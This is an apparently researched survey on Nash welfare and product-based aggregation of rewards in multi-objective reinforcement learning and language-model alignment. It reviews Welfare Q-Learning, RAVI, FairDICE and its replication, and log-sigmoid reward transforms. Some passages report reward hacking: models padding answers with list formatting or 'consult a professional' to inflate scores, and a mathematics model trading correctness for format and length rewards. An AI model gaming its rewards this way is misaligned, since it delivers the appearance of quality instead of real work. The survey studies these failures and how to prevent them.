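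Whether that is a real loss depends on whether each value is useful without the other. Suppose an agent is looking for the last two pieces of a puzzle, and only a finished puzzle has any worth. If each piece counts as 1 when found and 0 otherwise, the average of the products is the probability of finishing the puzzle. If the agent found one piece half the time and the other piece the rest of the time, each piece would average 1/2, but the agent would never finish the puzzle.

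If the chances of finding the two pieces are independent, the product of averages gives the same number. The two versions disagree when the values rise and fall together or when one rises as the other falls.

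## How do reinforcement learning agents maximize Nash welfare?

Standard reinforcement learning methods can't maximize either version of the product directly, because they rely on rewards that add up from one step to the next.

### Why adding up rewards stops working

These methods score each state by the total reward the agent can expect from there on. The Bellman equation computes this score one step at a time, as the reward for the best next action plus the score of the state that follows. The agent can ignore rewards it has already collected, because they add the same amount to every option.

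When an agent maximizes a product, the rewards it already has can change which option is best. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) describe an agent that can still collect either (1, 1) or (10, 0). If it has nothing yet, (1, 1) has the higher product. But if it already has (0, 10), the totals would be (1, 11) or (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100, so it should take (10, 0).

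Memory matters even in a task with only two steps. Suppose the agent adds 1 to A or 1 to B at each step, and both steps look the same to it.

| Policy | Average of products | Product of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Remember the first choice and make the other one | 1 | 1 |
| Choose at random each time | 0.5 | 1 |
| Choose A both times | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin once and make the same choice twice | 0 | 1 |

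A product taken at every step would be 0 for all four policies, since each step adds to only one value. An equally weighted sum would be 2 for all four.

An agent with a clock wouldn't need memory here, because it could always choose A first and B second. Fan and colleagues give a task in which a clock doesn't help. First, one of n people, chosen at random, receives one unit. The agent then picks one person to leave out and gives everyone else a unit. If it remembers who received the first unit, it can leave that person out, so everyone ends up with one unit and the geometric mean is 1. Without memory, it leaves out the right person with probability 1/n. Otherwise someone gets nothing and the geometric mean is 0. The average geometric mean is therefore 1/n, or 0.1 with ten people.

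Maximizing the product of averages doesn't require this kind of memory. But the effective weight on each value depends on that value's average over all runs, so the training algorithm can't evaluate an action without accounting for what the policy does everywhere else.

### Remembering what each value has received

Fan and colleagues take the geometric mean of the total rewards for each value in a run, and maximize the average of this mean over runs. They prove that finding the best policy is computationally hard even when nothing is random and the agent knows exactly how its environment works.

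In their proof, items arrive one at a time and the agent must give each to one of several people, who value the items differently. Finding the best policy then means finding the division with the highest Nash welfare. Computer scientists had already shown that no efficient algorithm can always get arbitrarily close to the best division unless P equals NP, which most of them doubt. The product of averages is easier to maximize, because random mixtures of policies make the set of attainable averages convex.

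Fan and colleagues therefore offer a method, Welfare Q-Learning, that is not guaranteed to find the best policy. It adapts Q-learning, which keeps a table that estimates the future reward of every action in every state. In Welfare Q-Learning, each entry is a list with one estimate per value. To choose an action, the agent adds the rewards it has already collected to each action's entry and takes the action whose total has the highest geometric mean. In the two-step task, an agent that has collected (1, 0) compares totals of (2, 0) and (1, 1) and chooses B.

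The method uses the rewards collected so far to choose actions but not to fill in the table. Suppose a state offers a choice between (1, 1) and (10, 0). The table records (1, 1) for that state because its product is higher, 1 rather than 0. An agent that has already collected (0, 10) and is deciding whether to go there will therefore expect totals of (1, 11), with a product of 11. If another state offers (3, 0), the agent will go to that one instead for a product of 30, although it could have had 100 by going to the first state and choosing (10, 0).

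Fan and colleagues also present a proof that the table's entries converge to fixed numbers, but it requires that a small change in the table never causes a larger change in the next update, which isn't always true. Suppose two actions have the entries (1, 1.01) and (10, 0.1), with products of 1.01 and 1. Lowering the first action's second entry to 0.99 gives the second action the larger product, so the update switches from using (1, 1.01) to using (10, 0.1). The entries may still converge in practice, but this proof doesn't establish that they do.

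They tested the method on a simulated taxi that carries one passenger at a time between several pairs of places. Each pair counts as a separate value. A delivery adds 30 to its pair's total, and an illegal pick-up or drop-off subtracts 10 from every pair's total. Because the geometric mean doesn't work with negative totals, they considered only policies whose totals never fell below zero.

The weighted sum had the lowest Nash welfare of the four methods, even with weights tuned to maximize it. It favoured the shortest trips and had the highest average reward. Welfare Q-Learning had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest average reward. Choosing actions from the same table without counting past rewards did worse on both measures. A simple rotation, which served one pair for 227 steps before moving to the next, came close to Welfare Q-Learning, but finding the right interval required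 a separate search.

In a second task, agents collected gold, gems and swords. With equal rewards for all three, the agent trained on the weighted sum neglected swords. When the researchers raised the reward for swords to 50, that agent collected swords and neglected gems. The agent trained on Nash welfare gathered about the same mix both times, as scale invariance predicts.

### Planning with the totals included

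Peng and colleagues, all of whom had worked on Welfare Q-Learning, fix the problem with the table by making the collected rewards part of the Bellman equation. Let V(s, R, t) be the best average score that an agent can reach from state s with collected rewards R and t steps left. When no steps are left, V is simply the geometric mean of R, or whatever other score the designer has chosen. Before that,

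V(s, R, t) = the highest average, over the available actions, of V(s′, R + r, t − 1),

where r is the list of rewards for the action and s′ is the state that follows. If later rewards count for less, the equation discounts r accordingly.

In the two-step task, V is 1 for an agent with totals (1, 0) and one step left, because it can still choose B. V is also 1 for an agent with totals (0, 1) and one step left, so the score at the start is 1. The equation carries the totals forward and scores them once, at the end, rather than adding separate scores for the past and the future.

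Planning is difficult because the rewards for each value can add up to many possible totals. The planning algorithm Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI) reduces the number by rounding each total down to a multiple of some spacing α. With d values and T steps, this still leaves about (T/α)^d combinations of totals to consider in every state at every step. For 100 steps and a spacing of 1, that is 10,000 combinations with two values and 10 billion with five.

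For any smooth score, RAVI comes within a chosen error ε of the best possible average if the spacing is small enough. The running time grows with the square of the number of states but exponentially with the number of values. This is consistent with the earlier hardness result, which allows any number of values.

The guarantee requires a lot of computation even with two values. Peng and colleagues derive it for a sum of logarithms, with 1 added inside each to limit the slope near zero. With 100 steps and an error of 0.1, their formula requires a spacing of 0.00025, or 160 billion combinations. In the experiments, they used a spacing of 1 and added only 0.00000001 inside the logarithm, which made the slope near zero up to 100 million times as steep. The results therefore show how well RAVI worked in these tasks, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

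They compared it with other methods on a 100-step taxi task in which each queue of passengers is a separate value. The table shows average Nash welfare.

| Queues | RAVI | Welfare Q-Learning | Serving each queue in turn | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **7.56** | 5.34 | 6.41 | 0 |
| 3 | **5.00** | 2.80 | 3.46 | 0 |
| 4 | **2.19** | 1.60 | 1.12 | 0 |
| 5 | **2.31** | 1.18 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum, here with equal weights, left at least one queue with nothing in every run. With two queues, its score on another, nearly additive measure implies an average reward of about 17 for one queue and nothing for the other. RAVI's geometric mean of 7.56 implies a total of at least 15, so serving both queues reduced the total reward only a little.

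RAVI did less well when Peng and colleagues set it to maximize the minimum. With two queues it reached 3.0, while serving each queue in turn reached 4.1. The coarse grid may be the cause, since a planner with a fine enough grid should do at least as well as a fixed rotation.

RAVI needs a model of the task. For agents without one, Peng and colleagues combine RAVI with an older exploration method, in which the agent tries the least familiar actions until it has learned enough about its surroundings to plan. The number of actions this takes also grows exponentially with the number of values.

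*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) tracks the total reward collected for each value and, at each step, gives the agent the amount by which its action changes the score of those totals. With a plain product as the score in the two-step task, the first choice earns 0 because one value is still at zero. A different second choice raises the product from 0 to 1 and earns 1, while repeating the first choice earns 0. These rewards always add up to the final product, so a standard algorithm can maximize their sum, provided the agent can see the totals.

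### Learning from recorded data

Maximizing the average of the products and maximizing the product of the averages can lead an agent to act differently, even in a tiny task. Peng and colleagues describe a taxi with three steps left that can finish with (3, 0) by serving only neighbourhood A, (0, 2) by serving only B, or (1, 1) by serving both. No weighted sum makes (1, 1) the best outcome, but the average of the products does. The product of the averages is highest when the taxi tosses a coin to decide whether to serve only A or only B. The averages are then 1.5 and 1, and their product is 1.5, but on every trip one of the neighbourhoods gets nothing.

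Kim and colleagues' FairDICE, which produced the balanced grid-world policy described earlier, maximizes the product of averages. It learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded runs. This suits tasks such as medical treatment, where trial and error could do harm.

Because the method takes logarithms of average returns, it can reduce the problem to a weighted sum whose weights it adjusts during training. It also estimates how much more or less often the best policy would take each recorded action than it appears in the data. It then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, using these estimates to set how much each one counts. A penalty with strength β keeps the policy close to the data.

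Suppose one action gives rewards of (1, 4) and another gives (3, 1). The policy that maximizes the product of the average rewards takes the first action with probability 7/12, or about 58 percent. The averages are then 1.83 and 2.75, and their product is 5.04, compared with 4 for always taking the first action and 3 for always taking the second. If the first action makes up 70 percent of the data, one version of the penalty raises the probability of taking it to 66 percent.

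Kim and colleagues also tested FairDICE on simulated robots with goals such as moving forward and saving energy. They reported that it matched or beat methods that searched over many sets of weights, and that β made little difference. Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE* found that these results came from a coding error. The program multiplied two lists of numbers in the wrong shape, which gave every recorded action equal weight, so the robots had only learned to imitate the data and the part of the method that balances the values had no effect. Kim and colleagues confirmed the error.

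With the error fixed, the results depended heavily on β, and most settings did worse than plain imitation. The corrected method clearly improved Nash welfare on one set of expert data, from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. On most of the other sets, it did about as well as imitation once Adema and colleagues had tuned β. Tuning is awkward for an offline method because it usually requires testing policies in the real setting.

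Adema and colleagues suggest that imitation did well partly because the agents that produced the data behaved alike and already balanced their goals. These tasks were therefore a poor test of whether a product protects neglected values.

The error did not affect the grid-world experiments, which Adema and colleagues reproduced exactly using the original team's code. They also confirmed that raising α, the setting that moves the rule from a sum towards the minimum, makes returns more even but slightly lowers the total return.

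FairDICE worked less well with unbalanced data. When 80 percent of the recorded visits went to one of the three goals, it still did much better than maximizing the sum, but Jain's index of evenness peaked between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for balanced data. In a larger task with 100 people, each counted as a separate value, FairDICE came close to a fair reference policy when it learned from random behaviour, but failed when it learned from a policy that favoured one group. An agent that learns only from recorded data may have few examples of how to serve the values that the data rarely cover.

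The data also set the zero point. For the robots, FairDICE rescales each reward so that the lowest value in the data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A single bad accident in the data can therefore put the zero far below that reward's usual level.

In reply to a reviewer, Kim and colleagues proposed handling negative returns with a curve that equals the logarithm above 1 and is quadratic below it. Adema and colleagues found that it worked about as well as the logarithm on two robot tasks. But the new curve is −1.5 at zero, while the logarithm falls without limit as a return approaches zero. With two values, the new curve therefore gives (0, 5) a higher total than (1, 1), so an agent maximizing that total can sacrifice one value for the other.

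### Which rule is fair to everyone?

These methods assume Nash welfare is the objective. Mandal and Gan (*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) instead ask which rule should rank policies when several people have different rewards. They propose four conditions and claim that only Nash welfare meets them all, if every state has at least four actions. Their version is the product of averages, with equal exponents.

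The first condition is that a policy ranks higher if it gives someone more and no one less. The second is that it doesn't matter which person is which. The third, continuity, is that if one policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two ties with it. The fourth, which contributes most to the result, is that the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio of what each person gets under one to what that person gets under the other.

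For two people, the product follows from these conditions in a few steps. Switching from (4, 1) to (2, 2) halves the first person's amount and doubles the second's, and so does switching from (2, 2) to (1, 4). By the ratio condition, both switches are improvements, both are losses, or both leave the ranking tied. But (4, 1) and (1, 4) must tie, because they differ only in who gets which amount, so (4, 1) also ties with (2, 2). The same argument shows that any two positive amounts tie with an equal split at their geometric mean. A larger equal split always ranks higher, so pairs are ranked by their product.

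Mandal and Gan show that the minimum fails the first condition and the ratio condition. The generalized Gini rule, a weighted sum that gives the largest weight to whoever is worst off, fails only the ratio condition. An ordinary sum also fails the ratio condition. So anyone who thinks absolute amounts matter, for example because the amounts are numbers of lives saved, has a reason to reject the ratio condition and with it the theorem's conclusion.

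The claim also holds only if every amount is positive. Mandal and Gan allow rewards of zero, and a product then breaks their first condition because it equals zero for both (0, 1) and (0, 2). The ratios are also undefined at zero.

They also prove that with n people, the Nash policy gives each person at least 1/n of what they would get under the policy that is best for the worst-off person. The proportional guarantee is stronger, since under it each person gets at least 1/n of the most they could get under any policy.

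### The cost of learning

An agent in an unfamiliar environment loses some reward while it learns. Regret is the difference between the best policy's score and the agent's, added up over all episodes. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

Mandal and Gan's algorithm keeps a range of plausible models of the task and plans as if the most favourable one were true. Over T episodes of H steps each, its regret is at most about nH^(n+1)√T for Nash welfare and H²√T for the minimum, ignoring factors that depend on the numbers of states and actions. Mandal and Gan also prove that no algorithm can avoid regret that grows exponentially in n for Nash welfare.

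The upper limit on regret for Nash welfare grows quickly with the number of people, n, mostly because the product's scale grows too. Each person can receive up to H, so the product can be as large as H^n. As a share of that maximum, the limit is nH√T. If the agent instead maximizes the smallest amount anyone receives, which can be at most H, the limit as a share of H is H√T. The limit for Nash welfare is therefore only n times as high.

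A bandit problem is a simpler case with a single state. In each round, the learner chooses one of several options, called arms, whose average rewards it doesn't know. Nash welfare can apply when several people share the choice. *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) multiplies their expected rewards so that, for example, no driver is left without passengers. The learner can first probe some arms to see what rewards they would give in that round. The product then uses the actual rewards for the probed arms and average rewards for the rest.

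Wang and Xu (2026), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits*, study agents that receive several kinds of reward. Each agent adds up its rewards using its own weights, and the algorithm maximizes the product of the agents' average weighted sums. The product therefore protects agents but not kinds of reward. If every agent gives speed a weight of 0.51 and comfort 0.49, the algorithm can still sacrifice comfort.

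The agents in this problem also have different average rewards for the same arm and can exchange information only with neighbours. Wang and Xu prove that their algorithm's regret for Nash welfare grows no faster than about T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. A second algorithm, which only seeks options on the Pareto front, achieves √T. For 10,000 rounds, these bounds are 1,000 and 100, before constant factors.

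They attribute the gap to fairness, but the two goals aren't equally demanding, since an option on the Pareto front can leave some kind of reward at zero. They also report that earlier algorithms achieved a √T rate for Nash welfare when agents could pool their observations, so limited information explains at least part of the gap. They call the slower rate unavoidable in their setting, though their theorem gives only an upper limit.

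Nash welfare can also apply to rounds. In a drug trial, each round is a patient and each arm is a treatment. Earlier work averaged each patient's chance of success over all the ways the trial might have gone, then took the geometric mean over patients. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (Ghosh, 2026) takes the geometric mean within each trial first, because a real trial happens only once.

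The order matters if one treatment never works. An algorithm that assigns treatments at random gives every patient some chance of success, so the first score stays positive. But in any one trial, a single patient who receives the useless treatment makes the geometric mean zero, however well the others do. Ghosh proves that learning can't succeed in general if some treatment has an average of zero, because an algorithm has to try a treatment to find out whether it works.

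Ghosh therefore assumes that every treatment has at least a small minimum chance of success, though the algorithm doesn't need that minimum as an input. Average regret per patient then shrinks at the same rate as in the earlier work, roughly in proportion to 1/√T, and the minimum has only a minor effect. The same problem arises for any agent that multiplies values within each run and has to explore, if one bad trial can leave a value at zero for good.

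### What the studies measure

Most of the studies don't report how the worst-off value or person fared under the product, so these results are limited evidence on whether it protects every value or person.

| Study | What it maximizes | Rewards it assumes | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Average of geometric means | Totals of zero or more | Nash welfare and average reward |
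| Peng and colleagues | Average of geometric means | 0 to 1 per step | Nash welfare, with the minimum in separate runs |
| Kim and colleagues (FairDICE) | Product of averages | Positive average returns, with robot rewards rescaled to 0 to 1 | Nash welfare, total return and evenness, plus separate returns for the robots |
| Mandal and Gan | Product of averages | 0 to 1 per step | Limits on regret |
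| Wang and Xu | Product of agents' averages | 0 to 1 | Regret |
| Ghosh | Average of geometric means over rounds | 0 to 1, with a positive average for every arm | Regret |

The minimums in Peng and colleagues' table come from agents trained to maximize the minimum, so they don't show how low any queue fell under Nash welfare. The Nash score can't show this either, because totals of (2, 2, 2, 2, 4) and (1, 1, 1, 8, 8) have the same geometric mean, about 2.3, even though the lowest total is twice as high in the first.

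Total reward is even less informative. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) trained groups of agents by several methods and reported total return, Nash welfare and the lowest return of any agent. In Clean Up, a game about harvesting apples, the method with the highest total return produced 1,405 apples and had a Nash welfare of 65. The method with the highest Nash welfare, 270, produced 1,353 apples, 4 percent fewer, but its agents shared them far more evenly.

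## How are language-model reward models combined so that every one must be satisfied?

Most methods for maximizing Nash welfare need rewards of zero or more, measured from a meaningful zero. Reward models for language models provide neither, because the comparisons they learn from fix only the differences between scores. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer one response to another is

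σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two responses' scores, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that the unknown constant in the scores can differ from one prompt to the next.

Moving a value's zero point can change which option has the highest product, so if raw scores were multiplied, the winning response could depend on arbitrary zero points.

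### From scores to probabilities

Wang and colleagues solve this problem by replacing each score with the probability that the response beats a chosen reference response to the same prompt. They derive this replacement from the way developers usually train a language model on a reward.

Training typically maximizes the average of some score u, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a number γ times the KL divergence, which measures how much the new model's distribution of responses differs from the old one. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to

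(its probability under the starting model) × e^(u/γ).

Now suppose that every response is either good or bad, and the developer wants only good ones. One way to get them would be to sample from the starting model and throw away the bad responses. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each response would then be proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × P(good).

With γ = 1, the two formulas match if e^u = P(good), so u should be log P(good). For other values of γ, Wang and colleagues raise P(good) to the power 1/γ in the second formula, which gives the same u.

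It remains to say what counts as good. Wang and colleagues count a response as good if people would prefer it to the reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this has probability σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score. So

u = log σ(r − r_ref).

The unknown constant appears in both r and r_ref, so it cancels.

With several properties, the developer wants responses that are good on all of them. If the judgements are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms:

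u = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + … + log σ(rₙ − rₙ,ref).

This is the product rule with equal exponents, applied to probabilities of beating the reference. It combines the properties within each response, so a model can't score well by alternating between helpful but harmful responses and harmless but useless ones.

The independence assumption is necessary because each reward model covers only one property. If a response has a 50 percent chance of being good on each of two properties, its chance of being good on both could be anything from 0 to 50 percent, and is 25 percent if the two are independent. Helpfulness and harmlessness may still be related across responses, but for a given prompt and response, knowing the judgement on one must not change the probability of the judgement on the other.

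Judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness won't always be independent. Readers who think a piece of medical advice is wrong will probably call it both unhelpful and harmful. If half of all readers think it is wrong, its chance of being good on both properties is close to 50 percent, but the formula multiplies the two probabilities and gives 25 percent. This counts the same flaw twice, as a product of values does when a designer lists one value under two names.

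### What the transformation changes

Wang and colleagues compare two responses. One has a 0.9 probability of beating the reference on each property, while the other has a probability of 0.45 on the first and 0.99 on the second. A raw score, measured relative to the reference, is the logarithm of the odds of winning. Adding raw scores therefore multiplies the odds, while adding transformed scores multiplies the probabilities.

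| Probabilities of beating the reference | Product of odds | Product of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 9 × 9 = 81 | 0.81 |
| 0.45 and 0.99 | 0.82 × 99 = 81 | 0.45 |

The two responses' raw scores have the same sum, so training on that sum doesn't change their relative probability from the starting model. With γ = 1, training on the transformed scores raises the balanced response's relative probability by a factor of about 1.8. A weaker penalty of γ = 0.1 would make the factor nearly 400.

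Odds rise sharply when a response that is already very good improves slightly. If a response's probability of winning rises from 0.99 to 0.999, its odds rise from 99 to 999. Training on the raw score with γ = 1 would multiply the better response's probability relative to the other's by about 10, while training on the transformed score would multiply it by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues argue that people would hardly notice the difference between two such responses, and that a reward model probably can't detect it reliably.

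### The helpfulness and harmlessness experiment

They tested the method on Anthropic's public datasets of human comparisons, about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of the data to train two small reward models with 220 million parameters each, and the other half to train the language model, a small version of Google's PaLM 2.

The first runs trained for one property at a time. For helpfulness, the reference was the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, estimated from samples of 64 responses. For harmlessness, it was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". The results were evaluated with a larger reward model not used in training and with a bigger PaLM 2 model that picked the better of two responses. By both measures, the transformed score gave better results than the raw score at every distance from the starting model.

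Models trained on the transformed score also had fewer very low and very high scores, and less often used tricks that raise reward-model scores. Models trained on raw scores often made their answers seem helpful by formatting them as lists, or harmless by telling people to consult a professional.

The reference score was essential. In a further helpfulness test, Wang and colleagues kept the log-sigmoid but set the reference score to 0 for every prompt, and the results were worse than with raw scores. Each prompt's scores can include a different unknown constant, so a score of 0 may be excellent on one prompt and poor on another.

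They then trained for both properties together, using only prompts from the helpfulness data. A response counted as a win if the larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both properties. Training on the transformed scores produced more wins than training on the best weighted sum of raw scores, and the scores for the two properties ended up closer together. The same happened when, instead of training, they picked the best of up to 191 sampled responses.

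This is good evidence that the transformation works as intended. Wang and colleagues tried nine weightings of the raw scores and reported the one that did best on their measure, which should have helped the weighted sum. But a win required success on both properties, which the transformed score is designed to reward and the weighted sum is not. The judge was also trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their mistakes. The result dates from 2024 and covers only small models and two properties.

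In the combined runs for picking the best response, both references were the starting model's medians. For training, Wang and colleagues raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile because the best weighted sum had given helpfulness slightly more weight. A higher reference makes a property count for more, so references serve the same purpose as weights, and the developer still has to choose them.

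### Little protection far below the reference

If a property's score is z above its reference, its effective weight is the slope of log σ(z). This slope is 1 − σ(z), the probability of losing to the reference.

| Score minus reference | Probability of winning | Transformed score | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | −10.00 | 1.00 |
| −5 | 0.007 | −5.01 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
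| 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.993 | −0.007 | 0.007 |

When levels are multiplied directly, a value's effective weight grows without limit as its level approaches zero, but with the sigmoid σ(z) the weight never exceeds 1. Far below the reference, σ(z) is almost the same as e^z, and a product of exponentials ranks responses just as the sum of their exponents does.

The rule still protects a neglected property when the other one has reached its reference. Suppose harmlessness is 5 below its reference and helpfulness is at its own. Raising harmlessness to its reference adds 4.3 to the transformed score, while raising helpfulness, however far, adds at most 0.69. The rule protects the bad property by limiting how much the good one can add, not by applying a growing penalty to the bad one.

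This limit has almost no effect when both properties are far below their references. For example, a response that is 3 below on helpfulness and 9 below on harmlessness has the same total raw score as one that is 6 below on both. With γ = 1, the transformed score raises the balanced response's relative probability by less than 5 percent. Both properties are most likely to be far below their references on difficult prompts, where the starting model rarely produces a good response and protecting a neglected property matters most.

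When no factor can exceed 1, no factor can be smaller than the product, but this guarantee also gives little protection here. Suppose a developer scores two properties and picks the sampled response with the highest product. If the most balanced response has only a 1 percent chance of beating the reference for each property, the chosen response is guaranteed only a 0.01 percent chance on each.

Setting very demanding references therefore doesn't make the rule stricter. It puts more responses in the region where the rule behaves like a sum.

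### Later versions

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) designed a different curve in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*. They started from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe goods that are extremely valuable to someone who has almost none. The logarithm meets these conditions, but it has to start from zero, and they wanted developers to be able to choose the threshold. In the version they preferred, a score r above the threshold τ becomes log(r − τ + 1), and a score below it becomes β(r − τ), a straight line with slope β.

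In their experiment, they transformed only the harmlessness score, with a threshold of 0 and a slope of 2, and added the raw helpfulness score. Below the threshold, this is a weighted sum in which two extra units of helpfulness make up for losing one unit of harmlessness, no matter how harmful the response already is. Because the slope is constant there, the transformation does not meet the Inada condition that matters most for protection, which is that the slope grows without limit. The meaning of the 0 threshold also depends on the reward model's unknown constant.

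Even so, the results improved. The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and had a larger Gemma model compare it with one trained on the plain sum. Not counting ties, the new model won 75 percent of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52 percent on helpfulness. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested the log-sigmoid with a single reward model on Gemma2-2B. They compared each trained model with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, and adjusted for answer length. The model trained on the raw score won only 0.1 percent of comparisons. The model trained with the log-sigmoid won 47.6 percent, so it was still slightly worse than the starting model. Training on the probability σ(r − r_ref), without the logarithm, did best, at 70.8 percent.

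Fu and colleagues conclude that rewards should be bounded. The log-sigmoid has an upper limit but no lower one, so very bad responses can produce extreme scores. Dropping the logarithm leaves a probability between 0 and 1, but if a developer adds these probabilities across several reward models, a response with 0.99 and 0.01 beats one with 0.49 and 0.49, which again sacrifices a property. Multiplying the probabilities instead avoids this and keeps the combined score between 0 and 1. *C-MORAL* does something similar for molecules, using a sigmoid to put each property on a scale from 0 to 1 before taking the geometric mean.

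The log-sigmoid helps less when the reward models all measure overall quality. *CSPF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it to combine three such models and predict which of two responses people prefer. On one benchmark, it was right 59.5 percent of the time, compared with 58.9 percent for a plain average and 60.2 percent for the best single model. The test measured agreement with people's overall preferences, so it provides little evidence about whether the log-sigmoid protects separate properties.

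### When each reward model stands for a group of people

Reward models can also represent different people or groups. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) predicted how much each participant would agree with a proposed consensus statement, then combined the predictions using several rules, including their product. It assumed that different people's scores were comparable.

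Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, show why it helps to train a separate reward model for each group. In their example, half of the population gives responses A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. If a developer pools everyone's comparisons, each pair of responses splits evenly, so a single reward model can't identify B as the compromise. With separate models, the product of the two groups' rewards is 0.25 for B and 0 for A and C.

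Tossing a coin between A and C would also give each group an average of 0.5, but Zhong and colleagues consider only policies that give one fixed response to each prompt. They average each group's reward over all prompts before multiplying, so a policy can favor one group on every prompt about a certain topic as long as it makes up for this on other prompts.

The unknown constant matters here too. Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to every reward to make them all positive, and acknowledge that different constants can lead to different policies. If B, the compromise, were worth only 0.4 to each group, the choice of constant would determine whether B had the highest product.

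| Response | Rewards for the two groups | Product | Product after adding 1 to each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 0 | 0 | **2** |
| B | 0.4 and 0.4 | **0.16** | 1.96 |
| C | 0 and 1 | 0 | **2** |

Both versions fit the comparisons equally well, but the second leaves one group with its least favourite response.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* that Zhong and colleagues also considered a form of Nash bargaining that subtracts each group's lowest reward before multiplying. This cancels the constants, but an option that would never be chosen can change the winner, as with Abdullah's grants. Adding a fourth response that both groups rated at −1 would give the products in the last column.

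Zhong and colleagues' method estimates the lowest Nash welfare that is still plausible for each policy given the data, then picks the policy for which this is highest. They prove that this policy comes close to the highest possible Nash welfare for a given constant. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons from each group. The chosen policy also lies close to the Pareto front.

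These guarantees require that developers know which group each comparison came from, that people answer honestly, and that the data cover the kinds of responses the best policy would give. Each group's reward must be a weighted sum of known features, with weights that follow a few patterns shared by all the groups. The method doesn't guarantee each group a fixed share of its maximum, because the proportional guarantee depends on random mixtures. In a simulation with 24 groups, the method came closer to the best Nash welfare than a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons, which stayed well short even with more data.

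Park and colleagues propose a different family of rules, which scores a response by

(1/α) × log[(e^(αr₁) + … + e^(αrₙ))/n].

As α approaches 0, this becomes the average of the groups' rewards, and as α goes to −∞, it becomes the minimum. Adding the same constant to every group's reward doesn't change which response wins. But separately trained reward models can each have a different constant, and those differences can change which response wins. For example, with α = −1, response B (rewards 0.4 and 0.4) beats response A (rewards 1 and 0), but adding 1 to only the second group's rewards makes A win.

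Xiong and Singh combine rewards using power means, a family that includes the sum, the product and the minimum. They fix the constants by requiring every reward to have the same average under a chosen base policy, and they let each group have its own weights and power mean. Their method sets a target for the power mean and approaches it through a series of weighted sums, each time giving more weight to whatever is furthest behind. They prove that the gap between its result and the best attainable one shrinks with more data and more rounds.

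In practice, they still had to deal with negative rewards. For a Llama 2 model trained to be harmless and helpful, they tried replacing negative rewards with zero and then combining the rewards directly. With equal weights, the result was 1.31 from the target, compared with 0.015 for their own method and 0.078 for the better of two weighted-sum methods. They suspect that the replacement left the optimizer with no slope to follow. These tests used the sum of square roots, not the product, and measured the distance that their method is designed to reduce. For harmlessness and humour, their method barely beat the best weighted-sum method, at 0.720 compared with 0.723.

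More recent work keeps the same basic approach. *APPA* (2026) replaces the single reward in standard training with a combination of the groups' rewards that adapts during training. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the behaviour of such methods depends strongly on the chosen welfare function, and warns that people may misreport their preferences to influence the model.

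A product can make misreporting especially effective. In one of Park and colleagues' proposals, people assign probabilities to the possible answers, and one option is to combine these by their geometric mean. Anyone can then veto an answer by giving it a probability of zero. If two people report (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), only the middle answer keeps a nonzero probability. That seems a fair compromise if both reports are honest, but people could also report zero dishonestly to block an answer. Park and colleagues therefore design charges that make honest reporting each person's best choice, assuming that people care only about the charge and how far the combined result is from their own opinion.

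## What happened when products and sums were used to train language models?

Training a language model on a weighted sum of rewards can sacrifice one value within a few steps. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems using an equally weighted sum of three rewards: one each for a correct answer, the required format and a suitable length. Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of a possible 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

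The model had learned to write short, well-formatted answers that were wrong. Such an answer scores 2, while a correct answer that breaks the length and format rules scores 1. As wrong answers became more common, fewer groups of sampled responses contained a correct one, so the model had little to relearn accuracy from. Yuan and colleagues call this aggregation-induced reward hacking. Reward hacking usually means exploiting a flaw in a reward, but here each reward measures something useful and the problem comes from adding them.

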